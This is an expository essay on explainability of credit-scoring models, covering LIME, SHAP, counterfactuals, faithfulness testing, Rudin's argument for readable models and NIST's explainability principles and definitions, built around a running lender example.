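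Security is another common reason for withholding information. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit information about how a system works, but the risk depends on the level of detail. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protect their model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. If material is too sensitive to publish, a company can show it only to an auditor, though everyone else then has to trust the auditor's account of what it contains.

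## What explainability means: how explanations are made and tested

A lender can explain its decisions even if it won't publish its model or its engineers can't understand the model. A developer can make a system explainable by building a model that people can understand, or by applying a separate explanation method to one they can't.

Anyone who has the lender's old formula can read it and see why an applicant scored 8. That explanation must be accurate because it is the calculation itself. For the learned model, the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact. Many of these methods submit a large number of inputs to the model and summarise the outputs. An analyst can use them without seeing inside the model, but the summary may not match the model's actual calculation.

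An explanation can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the whole model. In the learned model described earlier, an address in district B has no effect on an applicant's score at an income of £40,000 but lowers it by 16 points at £60,000. A local explanation for someone on £40,000 correctly leaves the address out, but a regulator who read only that explanation would miss the penalty.

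### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model around a single decision. It is one of the two post-hoc methods that researchers study most in credit scoring, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). To explain the learned model's decision on one applicant, an analyst would:

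1. create several thousand imaginary variants of the applicant by randomly changing the income, the missed payments and the address;
2. run each variant through the model and record its score;
3. weight the variants so that those most like the real applicant count most;
4. fit a short points formula to the weighted scores, with few enough features for a person to read.

The points in the fitted formula are the explanation. LIME fits the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how much g's outputs differ from those of the real model f for cases near the applicant, π defines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity.

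The result depends on the definition of "near". For the applicant on £40,000, the fitted district penalty is zero if the neighbourhood is narrow, but about 8 points if variants on £60,000 count as much as those on £40,000. The result also depends on chance, because the variants are random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that repeated LIME explanations of the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as those of SHAP, the other popular method. Running LIME again changed the order of the features more than grouping people's ages into bands did.

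LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% right on test posts from the same collection. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with religion. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. People without machine learning expertise were good at picking the better version from the explanations, even though the worse version had scored higher on the original test.

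The classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow comes from the same paper. The researchers made it faulty on purpose by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf and no husky stood in front of snow. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

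The snow showed up in explanations of individual photographs. A penalty that affects only district B residents on £60,000 won't show up unless somebody asks for an explanation of one of their cases. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed a way to choose a small set of decisions whose explanations together cover the features that matter most across the data. This gives an analyst a broader view of the model, but it is still based on a handful of cases.

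### Shapley values

SHAP starts from an average score and divides the gap between it and the applicant's score among the features. An explanation of this type, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output, is a feature attribution. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a team of players has won. The share of feature i is

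φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and S is any group of them that excludes i. The term f(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in some reference group. The last bracket is therefore the change in the average score when someone who knows the features in S also learns feature i. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, so φᵢ averages the change over every order in which someone could learn the features.

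When features interact, the points attributed to each depend on the order in which they are changed. Suppose that the learned model gives 4 points for every £10,000 of income, as the old formula did, apart from its unusual treatment of district B. An applicant there on £60,000 gets 24 points for income but loses 16 as a penalty, and so scores 8. An analyst compares this applicant with someone on £40,000 who lives elsewhere and scores 16. If the analyst first raises the second person's income to £60,000, the score rises by 8, and changing the address to district B then removes 16. If the analyst changes the address first, the score stays the same, and the higher income then triggers the penalty, for a net loss of 8 points. Averaged over the two orders, income gets 0 and district gets −8, which add up to the difference between the two scores. The zero is easy to misread, because income matters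 a great deal here. The same applicant on £40,000 would score 16 and get the loan.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share doesn't fall when the model changes to give it a larger effect. With 2,000 features there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ groups to average over, so analysts estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts for particular types of model.

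For a formula that just adds up points, the order makes no difference. If the analyst lets the features vary independently, each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. Suppose that applicants as a whole earn £50,000 on average, have 0.2 missed payments and live in district B in a quarter of cases. Their average score under the old formula is 16. The refused applicant, on £40,000 with a clean record, gets −4 for income, +2 for payments and −8 × (1 − 0.25) = −6 for district. The analyst could instead compare the applicant with district B residents who have the same average income and payment record:

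| Reference group | Average score | Income | Payments | District | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 16 | −4 | +2 | −6 | 8 |
| District B applicants | 10 | −4 | +2 | 0 | 8 |

Both rows are correct. The address is the main reason for the low score when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but it is not a reason when the comparison is with other people in district B, because living there lowers all their scores by the same amount.

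*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses Shapley values to explain credit refusals by comparing refused applicants with ones who passed. It warns that even if the values add up exactly, this does not show that the reference group is appropriate. It groups the data into six blocks, which reduces the work to 2⁶ = 64 model runs per comparison but makes the reasons less specific. For example, if a refusal is attributed to the revolving credit block, the applicant may have a high balance, a low limit or both.

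The reasons a lender gives for refusing an applicant can depend on whom it compares the applicant with. American lenders must disclose all the principal reasons for a refusal, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the official guidance does not require a particular method for selecting them. A lender that compared applicants only with their neighbours could cite income and leave out the district they share.

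Analysts must also decide how to treat correlated features. Suppose the formula ignores ethnicity, but most people in district B belong to one ethnic group. Learning an applicant's ethnicity then changes the score an analyst would expect, so a version of SHAP that preserves correlations gives ethnicity a nonzero attribution, while a version that varies each feature independently gives it zero. *Null importance* (2026) concludes that the meaning of a zero attribution depends entirely on this choice. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), preserving correlations can also hide discrimination, because part of the attribution for a protected characteristic moves to features correlated with it.

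### Counterfactual explanations

Someone refused a loan may care less about how much each factor contributed to the decision than about what would have got the loan approved. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed addressing this with counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the input would have changed the output, with everything else held constant. Such an explanation doesn't require the applicant to understand the model or the company to reveal it.

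To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an imaginary applicant x′ who is as similar as possible to the real applicant x but gets the desired result. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output, d measures the distance between the two applicants, and the program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

For the applicant who scored 8, "earn £5,000 more" and "live elsewhere" are both true counterfactuals, and the distance measure determines which is closer. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature usually varies. This works for income but not for district, because three-quarters of applicants live outside district B, which makes the median absolute deviation zero. The lender therefore has to choose a number for how big a change moving house is.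 In its letter, the lender will recommend a higher income if that number is large and mention the address if it is small.

A poor distance measure can also produce explanations that describe people who could not exist. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. Their first attempts at explanations included a student with a race of −0.4, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and one with a grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum.

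With a better measure and race restricted to 0 or 1, Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactuals for five students. To get an average predicted grade, the two black students would have had to be white and have a different exam score. The counterfactuals for the three white students changed only the exam score. All five came from the same network, so anyone who saw only the white students' explanations would not have known that race mattered. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual can show that a decision depended on a protected characteristic, but one that leaves the characteristic out is no evidence that it was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistics to work better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias.

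The lender now has two sets of attributions and two counterfactuals for one refusal. All four are accurate, but an auditor looking for the district penalty would find it in only two. The lender could therefore avoid mentioning district B without saying anything false.

### Testing whether an explanation is accurate

Explanation accuracy, also called faithfulness, is how correctly an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. It is easy to check for the old formula because everyone can see the correct explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way on readable models that used at most ten features for any case, and LIME found more than 90% of those features. Nobody has a known correct explanation to compare against for the learned model, so researchers need indirect tests.

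In a deletion test, the tester removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also describes the reverse, in which the tester keeps only the top features and checks whether the output stays the same. Suppose an explanation of the refusal ranks district first. It does well on a deletion test if the tester replaces "district B" with "elsewhere", because the score rises from 8 to 16, whereas replacing the applicant's income with the average of £50,000 raises it only to 12.

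But the tester could equally replace each value with that of a typical district B applicant. Removing the district then changes nothing, and the explanation appears to have ranked the wrong feature first. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this problem is general. The ranking of attribution methods on deletion tests, and on insertion tests that add features back, depends heavily on what replaces the missing input.

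Deletion may also produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data, such as a photograph with a grey hole in it, and the model's output for these may reveal little about how it handles ordinary photographs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires an explanation to predict the effects of changes that the model was trained to handle. Other researchers retrain the model without the top features, but an outsider who can only submit inputs cannot do that. A simpler test checks whether the attributions add up to the output, but SHAP passes it by design, whichever reference group the analyst chooses.

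In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They reasoned that an explanation of what a model has learned should change when the model loses that knowledge. In one check, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it memorised the training images but could only guess on new ones.

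Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps stayed nearly the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. Guided Backpropagation highlighted most of a handwritten zero even when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. The failing maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, passed both checks, as did GradCAM.

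Some other methods gave mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the maps from Integrated Gradients, a popular attribution method, still showed the outline of a bird. But the pattern of pixels counting for and against the classification had changed completely, which a person comparing the maps could easily have missed.

Researchers have since disputed the design of the checks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a revised version that uses images combining several objects, and Guided Backpropagation passes it. Passing shows only that an explanation depends on the model in some way. Adebayo and colleagues also suggest a stricter rule: reject a method if its output stays the same under a change that matters for the task. The second row of the lender's table fails this rule, because the attributions would still be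 −4, +2 and 0 even if the lender raised the district penalty from 8 points to 80.

### When methods disagree

Analysts often run several explanation methods on the same decision, partly as a check. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

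The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One covered 1,000 German loan applicants, and another came from COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was stronger on the German data, which had 20 features instead of seven. On news articles, usually fewer than a tenth of the top-ranked words held the same position in two explanations. But on images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used the same image regions.

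Data scientists had no established way of deciding which explanation to trust. In a separate survey, 14 people said they had faced this problem in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules such as using a favourite method, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring accuracy.

Two explanations can disagree and both be right. LIME estimates how the score would change if a feature changed, so for the lender's old formula it gives income a value of +4 points per £10,000. SHAP gives the refused applicant −4 for income because they earn less than average. Before treating a disagreement as a sign of error, an analyst should check that both methods measure the same thing and use the same reference group.

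*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would reduce confusion for analysts, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Agreement also doesn't settle which model to explain. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP throughout but varied the model, and found that accurate models that made the same predictions could still have different attributions. A lender with several equally good models could therefore choose the one whose explanations are least likely to draw criticism.

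### What attributions cannot guarantee

People often use attributions to predict how a model's output would change if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot support such predictions in general. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on reference inputs. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its effect were the whole model.

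Suppose that an analyst has only the attributions and wants to know whether a small rise in income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Sensitivity is the analyst's chance of recognising a model in which the score rises, and specificity is the chance of recognising one in which it falls, each taken for the model on which the analyst does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

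An analyst who ignored the attributions and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

This happens because attributions depend on how the model scores people unlike the applicant. If the lender changes how its model scores people earning £90,000, the attributions for someone earning £40,000 can change, even if the model scores everyone earning about £40,000 exactly as before. The researchers could choose any way of scoring people similar to the applicant, and any attribution, and construct a model that had both.

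The theorem applies when the input can vary continuously and the reference group includes people outside the range of changes that the analyst is asking about. The type of model must also be flexible enough to follow one straight line near the applicant and bend elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. The theorem does not apply to linear models such as the lender's old formula. An analyst who knows that the applicant earns £10,000 less than average can divide the attribution of −4 by that gap and recover the formula's 4 points per £10,000.

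Trained models may rarely be as awkward as the ones in a proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined average performance. In a very simple family of curves, the attribution had the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which tested SHAP inside a language model, its scores correlated only modestly (0.26 to 0.28) with how strongly internal features affected the output, and were not reliably related to the direction of the effect.

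Some of this failure comes from reading attributions as predictions of what would happen if an input changed. The refused applicant's −4 for income did not mean that earning more would hurt. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results. The zero for income in the earlier example shows that this inference can be badly wrong.

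Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In their example, the question is whether small changes to ten features can noticeably alter a model's output, given that the output never changes too abruptly. About 20,000 queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to change together, so the approach suits a specific question about address and income better than an open-ended search through 2,000 features.

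Attributions are also harder to get right when features are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple models if one group of features is correlated, and proposes giving credit to groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are collinear (carry nearly the same information), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose the lender's data include both income and income tax paid. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mostly on tax. A ranking that is faithful to each model changes between runs, and one that stays the same is wrong about at least one of them, unless it is incomplete and leaves the two features unordered.

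### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks developers should not use unreadable models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader usually can't tell which ones.

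An explanation can also match a system's outputs but misdescribe how the system produced them. Reporters at ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She would call such a formula a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

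Rudin also disputes the usual reason for accepting unreadable models, that they are more accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, as in lending, she reports that complicated and simple models often perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped her team find and correct faults in the data. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending equally well. The COMPAS questionnaire is also so long that if staff mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error.

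Other researchers take the opposite view on accuracy. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and Krishna and colleagues cite higher accuracy as a reason for the interest in post-hoc methods. But the experiments by Krishna and colleagues fit Rudin's argument better, at least on tabular data. On the German loan data, logistic regression, which is close to a points formula, was right 74% of the time, compared with 70% for a neural network and 75% for the best of the four models. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression and the neural network tied at 84%. These datasets are small, however, and a lender with millions of past loans might gain more from a complex model.

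Another reply to Rudin is that a simple type of model can still be too large to follow, as Lipton points out and Ribeiro and colleagues also argue. Her claim that explanations must be wrong also applies only to explanations that try to imitate the whole model. The explanation "With £5,000 more income you would have been approved" does not try to imitate the model and can be exactly true, although it leaves a lot out.

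Readable models are harder to build for images and text. Rudin argues that developers can make even image classifiers partly readable without losing accuracy, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends the idea to language models. For ordinary loans, Rudin's argument is strong enough that a lender should have to show what it gains from an unreadable model. The lender could train a readable model on the same past loans and compare how well the two predict repayment. If the difference is negligible, it has little reason to give applicants and auditors an approximate explanation instead of the actual rule a readable model would use.

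## NIST's draft taxonomies and the framework that followed

A readable model comes with an exact explanation, but an applicant may still not understand it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treated accuracy and understanding as separate requirements when it set out to define explainable AI. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*, proposed four principles on the agency's behalf:

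- Explanation: a system gives evidence or reasons for all its outputs.
- Meaningful: the people who receive the explanations can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: an explanation correctly reflects the process that produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: a system operates only under the conditions its designers planned for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A false explanation can be meaningful. Suppose the lender tells the applicant who scored 8, "Your income is too low for a loan of this size." The applicant receives a reason and understands it, but the formula doesn't use the size of the loan. The final version of the report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), acknowledges that the explanation and meaningful principles together only call for explanations that are "intelligible to the intended audience".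 The explanation accuracy principle adds the requirement that explanations be true. The lender could satisfy that principle and still give the applicant an explanation they couldn't understand, for example by sending all five million parameters of its learned model.

An explanation can be accurate even when the decision is wrong. If the lender truthfully tells an applicant that it denied the loan because of their address, the explanation is accurate even if the applicant would have repaid in full. Phillips and colleagues note that researchers have standard measures of decision accuracy but are still developing standard measures of explanation accuracy.

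The knowledge limits principle restricts when a system may answer. In NIST's example, a program that identifies birds is given a picture of an apple. The program should report that it can't find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry to identify the species, the program should report that instead of guessing. Similarly, a lending model trained only on salaried borrowers should refer a self-employed applicant to a loan officer. A diagram in the final report presents knowledge limits as a property of explanations, which is odd, since a system could stay within its limits without explaining its answers.

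### A category for audits

According to ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Jonathon Phillips said when the draft came out that an explanation that satisfied an engineer might not work for someone with a different background. The draft accordingly sorted explanations into five categories by what they were for:

- user benefit, such as telling an applicant why the lender refused a loan;
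- societal acceptance, to win the public's trust in a system;
- regulatory and compliance, to assist audits against laws, regulations and safety standards;
- system development, to help engineers debug and improve a system;
- owner benefit, to serve the business that runs it, as when a film service explains a recommendation to keep a customer watching.

A chart in the draft placed an audit beside debugging, as a slow task that needs a lot of detail. This fairly describes how auditors and engineers work, but they may be looking for different faults. An engineer will find nothing to fix in a program that applies the district penalty as intended, and an auditor can't determine whether the penalty is lawful from more detail about the code.

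NIST accepted comments until 15 October 2020, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Alexa, Explain Yourself!* (2020) reported. Microsoft and IEEE, the engineers' professional association, were among those who objected to parts of the draft. IEEE complained that the five categories were circular and overlapping.

One explanation can fit several categories. If the lender announces that living in district B lowers an applicant's score by 8 points, that sentence helps an applicant decide where to apply, a regulator look for discrimination and an engineer check the code. The lender's candour might also win some public trust. The categories are also circular. "User benefit" covers whatever explanations benefit users, so a lender can't work out from the label what its explanation should contain. The compliance category has the same weakness, because an auditor might need the formula, the records of past decisions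 or the minutes of a meeting, depending on the law.

Two of the categories also create a temptation to give false explanations, because an explanation can win acceptance or keep a customer without being true. The explanation accuracy principle forbids this, but a company that measures success by public trust would have little reason to look for violations.

### What changed in the final text

NIST published the final text in September 2021, after a public workshop and the comment period. Under the draft, systems were to give reasons "for all outputs", according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *NIST Publishes Proposed Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020). In the final text, NIST acknowledged that not every AI system may need explanations, and applied the principles only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable. This seems sensible, because few people need to know why a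 spam filter moved an advertisement, and a universal requirement would have treated that decision like a loan refusal. But it also means that the principles can't settle whether a particular lender has to explain its decisions, since someone else, usually a legislator, has to decide that first.

Another change widened what counts as an explanation. A system now meets the explanation principle if it "delivers or contains" evidence or reasons for "outputs and/or processes". Phillips and colleagues define a process to include a system's design and workflow, its documentation, and information about the data its developers used. They give a model card as an example of an explanation.

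This helps auditors, who often need to know how a lender built and approved its model as well as why it refused one person. However, it removes much of the distinction between explainability and transparency, since a description of the training data would count as an explanation. Under the "and/or" wording, a lender could also meet the explanation principle by documenting its development process thoroughly, without ever giving a reason for an individual refusal.

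The word "contains" also allows the lender to store the reasons for each refusal in a log that only auditors can read, and give applicants no explanation. The system would still contain evidence for its outputs, and the auditors, as the intended audience, would understand it. The four principles don't require the lender to choose the applicant as the audience.

The final text replaces the five categories with a description of each explanation's purpose and style. Purpose is the question that the explanation should answer. Style covers the level of detail, the degree of interaction and the format. A loan system that always prints the same kind of reason is declarative, because the applicant cannot ask it anything else. One-way interaction lets a person submit different questions, and in two-way interaction the system can also reply with questions. Phillips and colleagues knew of no explanation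 system that did this in 2021, but language models now routinely support such conversations.

This scheme is better than the categories because it separates why a person wants an explanation from how the system delivers it. An applicant and a regulator can both want to know whether address affected a decision, and the lender can answer the applicant in a sentence and the regulator in a spreadsheet. But the revision also removed the separate category for audits. The final text refers to them only indirectly, in a remark that regulators may ask whether a system meets stated requirements. The abstract still mentions "five categories of explanation" that the report no longer contains.

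Phillips and colleagues allow the standard of accuracy to vary with the level of detail. They discuss the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which omits the reason forecasters expect a tornado. The omission makes the alert less accurate by some measures, but its brevity suits people who need to find shelter.

The report gives no rule for how much a lender may leave out before an explanation becomes misleading. A lender could tell an applicant "Your income was too low" and omit the district penalty, and NIST's flexible standard makes that sentence easier to defend.

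More detail also carries risks. Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations combined could expose a company's intellectual property. Anyone who learned the exact scores of four well-chosen applicants could work out the lender's whole points formula, even if each letter revealed little. They also consider the effects of inaccurate explanations. A wrong account of how an algorithm assessed a defendant's risk of rearrest could contribute to a miscarriage of justice.

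One sentence in the final text limits its usefulness to anyone auditing live systems: "the principles do not pertain to the system's usage during deployment." Phillips and colleagues may have meant only that they were not telling organisations how to use their systems. But the sentence is hard to reconcile with the knowledge limits principle, which covers what a system should do when it is given an unsuitable case in use. It also means that a company can't cite the four principles as NIST's instructions for checking a system after launch.

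### Two definitions of transparency

NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk*, a draft white paper from October 2021, sorts the characteristics of trustworthy AI into three groups, expanding on the eight that NIST had proposed earlier. Software can measure technical attributes, such as accuracy and reliability, without much human input. Socio-technical attributes, including explainability and interpretability, depend on human judgement. Guiding principles, such as fairness and accountability, express what a society values.

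Transparency appears in two of these groups, with a different meaning in each. In the overview, NIST lists it among the ways people perceive AI systems and equates it with whether a system's output is "sufficient to evaluate compliance". Later, NIST treats transparency as a guiding principle and defines it as "the extent to which information is available to a decision-maker". That information can include the training data, the model's structure, its intended use, and who made which decisions and when.

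Suppose a law requires the lender to be transparent, and the lender publishes a 2,000-page description of its learned model. If transparency means available information, every page helps the lender meet the requirement. If it means being able to evaluate compliance, the regulator can fail the lender when nobody could use those pages to check whether the lender complies with a discrimination statute.

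The compliance definition makes transparency almost the same as auditability. Like an audit, transparency in this sense can only be judged against a standard. For example, a log of every score, with the applicant's address and ethnic group, may be enough to test for unequal treatment, but it isn't enough to check whether the lender recorded missed payments correctly.

But this definition covers only a system's output, so it leaves out much of what an auditor needs. An auditor can't learn from the log who approved the 8-point penalty or what alternatives they considered. The later definition includes this kind of information. An auditor would want a definition that covers the wider range of material and also requires it to be enough to evaluate compliance. NIST doesn't combine the two definitions or acknowledge that they differ.

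The meaning of explainability shifts in a similar way. NIST says that attempts to increase it aim to provide "a programmatic description" of how a model generates predictions, but then defines it as the user's perception of how the model works. An applicant who believed the false letter about the size of the loan would have a clear but wrong perception of how the model worked. The white paper lists mistaken beliefs about a model as a risk, but its definition has no equivalent of the explanation accuracy principle that NIST had published the month before.

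NIST gives accountability the least attention. It relates accountability to "blame" and to identifying the responsible party when something goes wrong, and observes that cultures differ in how they assign blame. A responsible party is only half of accountability as Bovens defines it. The white paper's definition does not mention a forum that can question the lender, or any duty to justify the district penalty before harm occurs.

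### The psychological case for separating two words

NIST's white paper lists "explainable" and "interpretable" as separate attributes, although people often use the words interchangeably. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) makes the fullest argument for separating them. Broniatowski, who also co-wrote the four principles, says that an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's own goals and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's program has detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

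Broniatowski bases this on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory about how people remember and use information. According to the theory, people form several mental representations of the same thing at once, including a verbatim representation of the exact details and a gist of the essential meaning. When people make decisions, they prefer to use the least precise representation that still makes a meaningful distinction.

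The gist people take from the same numbers depends on what they already know. Broniatowski imagines several programs that detect malicious behaviour online by answering yes or no. One is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice would choose the first, but a computer scientist would see that it is barely better than a coin toss, and that reversing all the second program's answers would make it right 73.3% of the time.

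In a medical example, a system estimates that a patient's sore throat has a 5–10% chance of being bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation lists the symptoms and shows how their weights add up to that estimate. From an interpretation, the doctor learns that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could cause side effects, and could harm other people by encouraging resistance. A developer with no medical training can use the weights to find a fault, but a doctor with no training in machine learning will probably find the interpretation more useful. Broniatowski concludes that designers should tailor output to different users, and that defining explanation and interpretation separately would make it possible to write separate standards and measures for each.

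The evidence for this comes mostly from decades of experiments on how people understand information, especially numbers. Broniatowski describes the data supporting the distinction itself as preliminary. The distinction is still useful because it explains how the refused applicant can do the lender's sum without knowing whether a score of 8 is close to passing or far from it.

The distinction works less well on Broniatowski's example of a rejected application to rent a home. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and is therefore a risk, which suggests that they should establish one. The explanation is that a formula with certain weights put the application below a threshold. But Broniatowski adds that a person asked to explain the rejection might reply, "Your application was rejected because you don't have a rental history." The same fact then appears on both sides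 of the distinction, because for an applicant the lack of rental history is both the part of the mechanism that matters and the meaning of the result.

Judging an interpretation by a system's purpose also carries a risk. The lender's score is meant to identify people who are unlikely to repay, so a loan officer could interpret an 8 as "this applicant is a poor risk". The officer would understand what the score is for, but would learn only from an explanation that the district penalty produced the result. An auditor who received interpretations without explanations would learn what the lender believes about its applicants, but not whether it has good grounds for that belief.

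NIST's vocabulary also differs from that of most machine learning researchers, who call a model interpretable if a person can follow how it works. They would call the lender's points formula interpretable. In Broniatowski's sense, reading the formula gives an explanation, and the applicant still needs an interpretation of the score. A bank that ordered an "interpretable" model without defining the term could receive either a readable formula or an unreadable model with a helpful sentence attached to each score.

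### What happened, how and why

NIST drew on these ideas in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which offers voluntary guidance to organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which NIST also publishes separately, defines the terms and assigns a question to each. Transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user.

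The chapter lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. "Accountable and transparent" is one and "explainable and interpretable" is another. Auditability is not on the list, but NIST writes that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor, and "lend themselves to more thorough documentation, audit, and governance." NIST offers no evidence for this in the passage and does not specify whether it means audits of the model, of individual decisions or of the company.

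NIST is just as brief about the link between transparency and accountability: "Accountability presupposes transparency." Whether this is true depends on how transparency is defined. The rival airlines that complained about SABRE built their case on search results, which they could collect without any disclosure from American Airlines. If transparency requires a company to disclose how its system works, accountability can begin without it. The framework's definition is looser and refers to how much information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it. Search results would count under that definition, which makes the claim plausible but requires very little of the company.

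NIST's more useful point in the same passage is that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but it is hard to tell whether an opaque one has these faults, and to keep checking as it changes. An auditor therefore has a reason to want information, even if that information doesn't make the lender accountable.

The change from information for "a decision-maker" in the 2021 white paper to information for "individuals interacting with" the system could also matter to auditors. Read literally, the new wording leaves out an auditor who reads the lender's files but never applies for a loan, so a lender that gave its auditor everything and its applicants nothing would not be transparent at all. NIST probably didn't intend this, since it also wants information to suit the roles of the various people involved with a system.

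### Sorting the lender's disclosures

The table shows how each scheme classifies the same five things the lender could disclose about its old points formula, which makes the schemes easier to compare.

| Disclosure | Category in the 2020 draft | Attribute in the 2021 white paper | Question in the 2023 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula | System development or compliance | Transparency and explainability | How |
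| "With £5,000 more income you would have been approved" | User benefit | Explainability or interpretability | How or why |
| A log of all decisions, with addresses and ethnic groups | Compliance | Transparency, in both senses | What happened |
| "A score below 10 means that we think you are unlikely to repay" | User benefit | Interpretability | Why |
| Minutes of the meeting that chose the 8-point penalty | Compliance, if they count as an explanation | Transparency, as available information | What happened or why |

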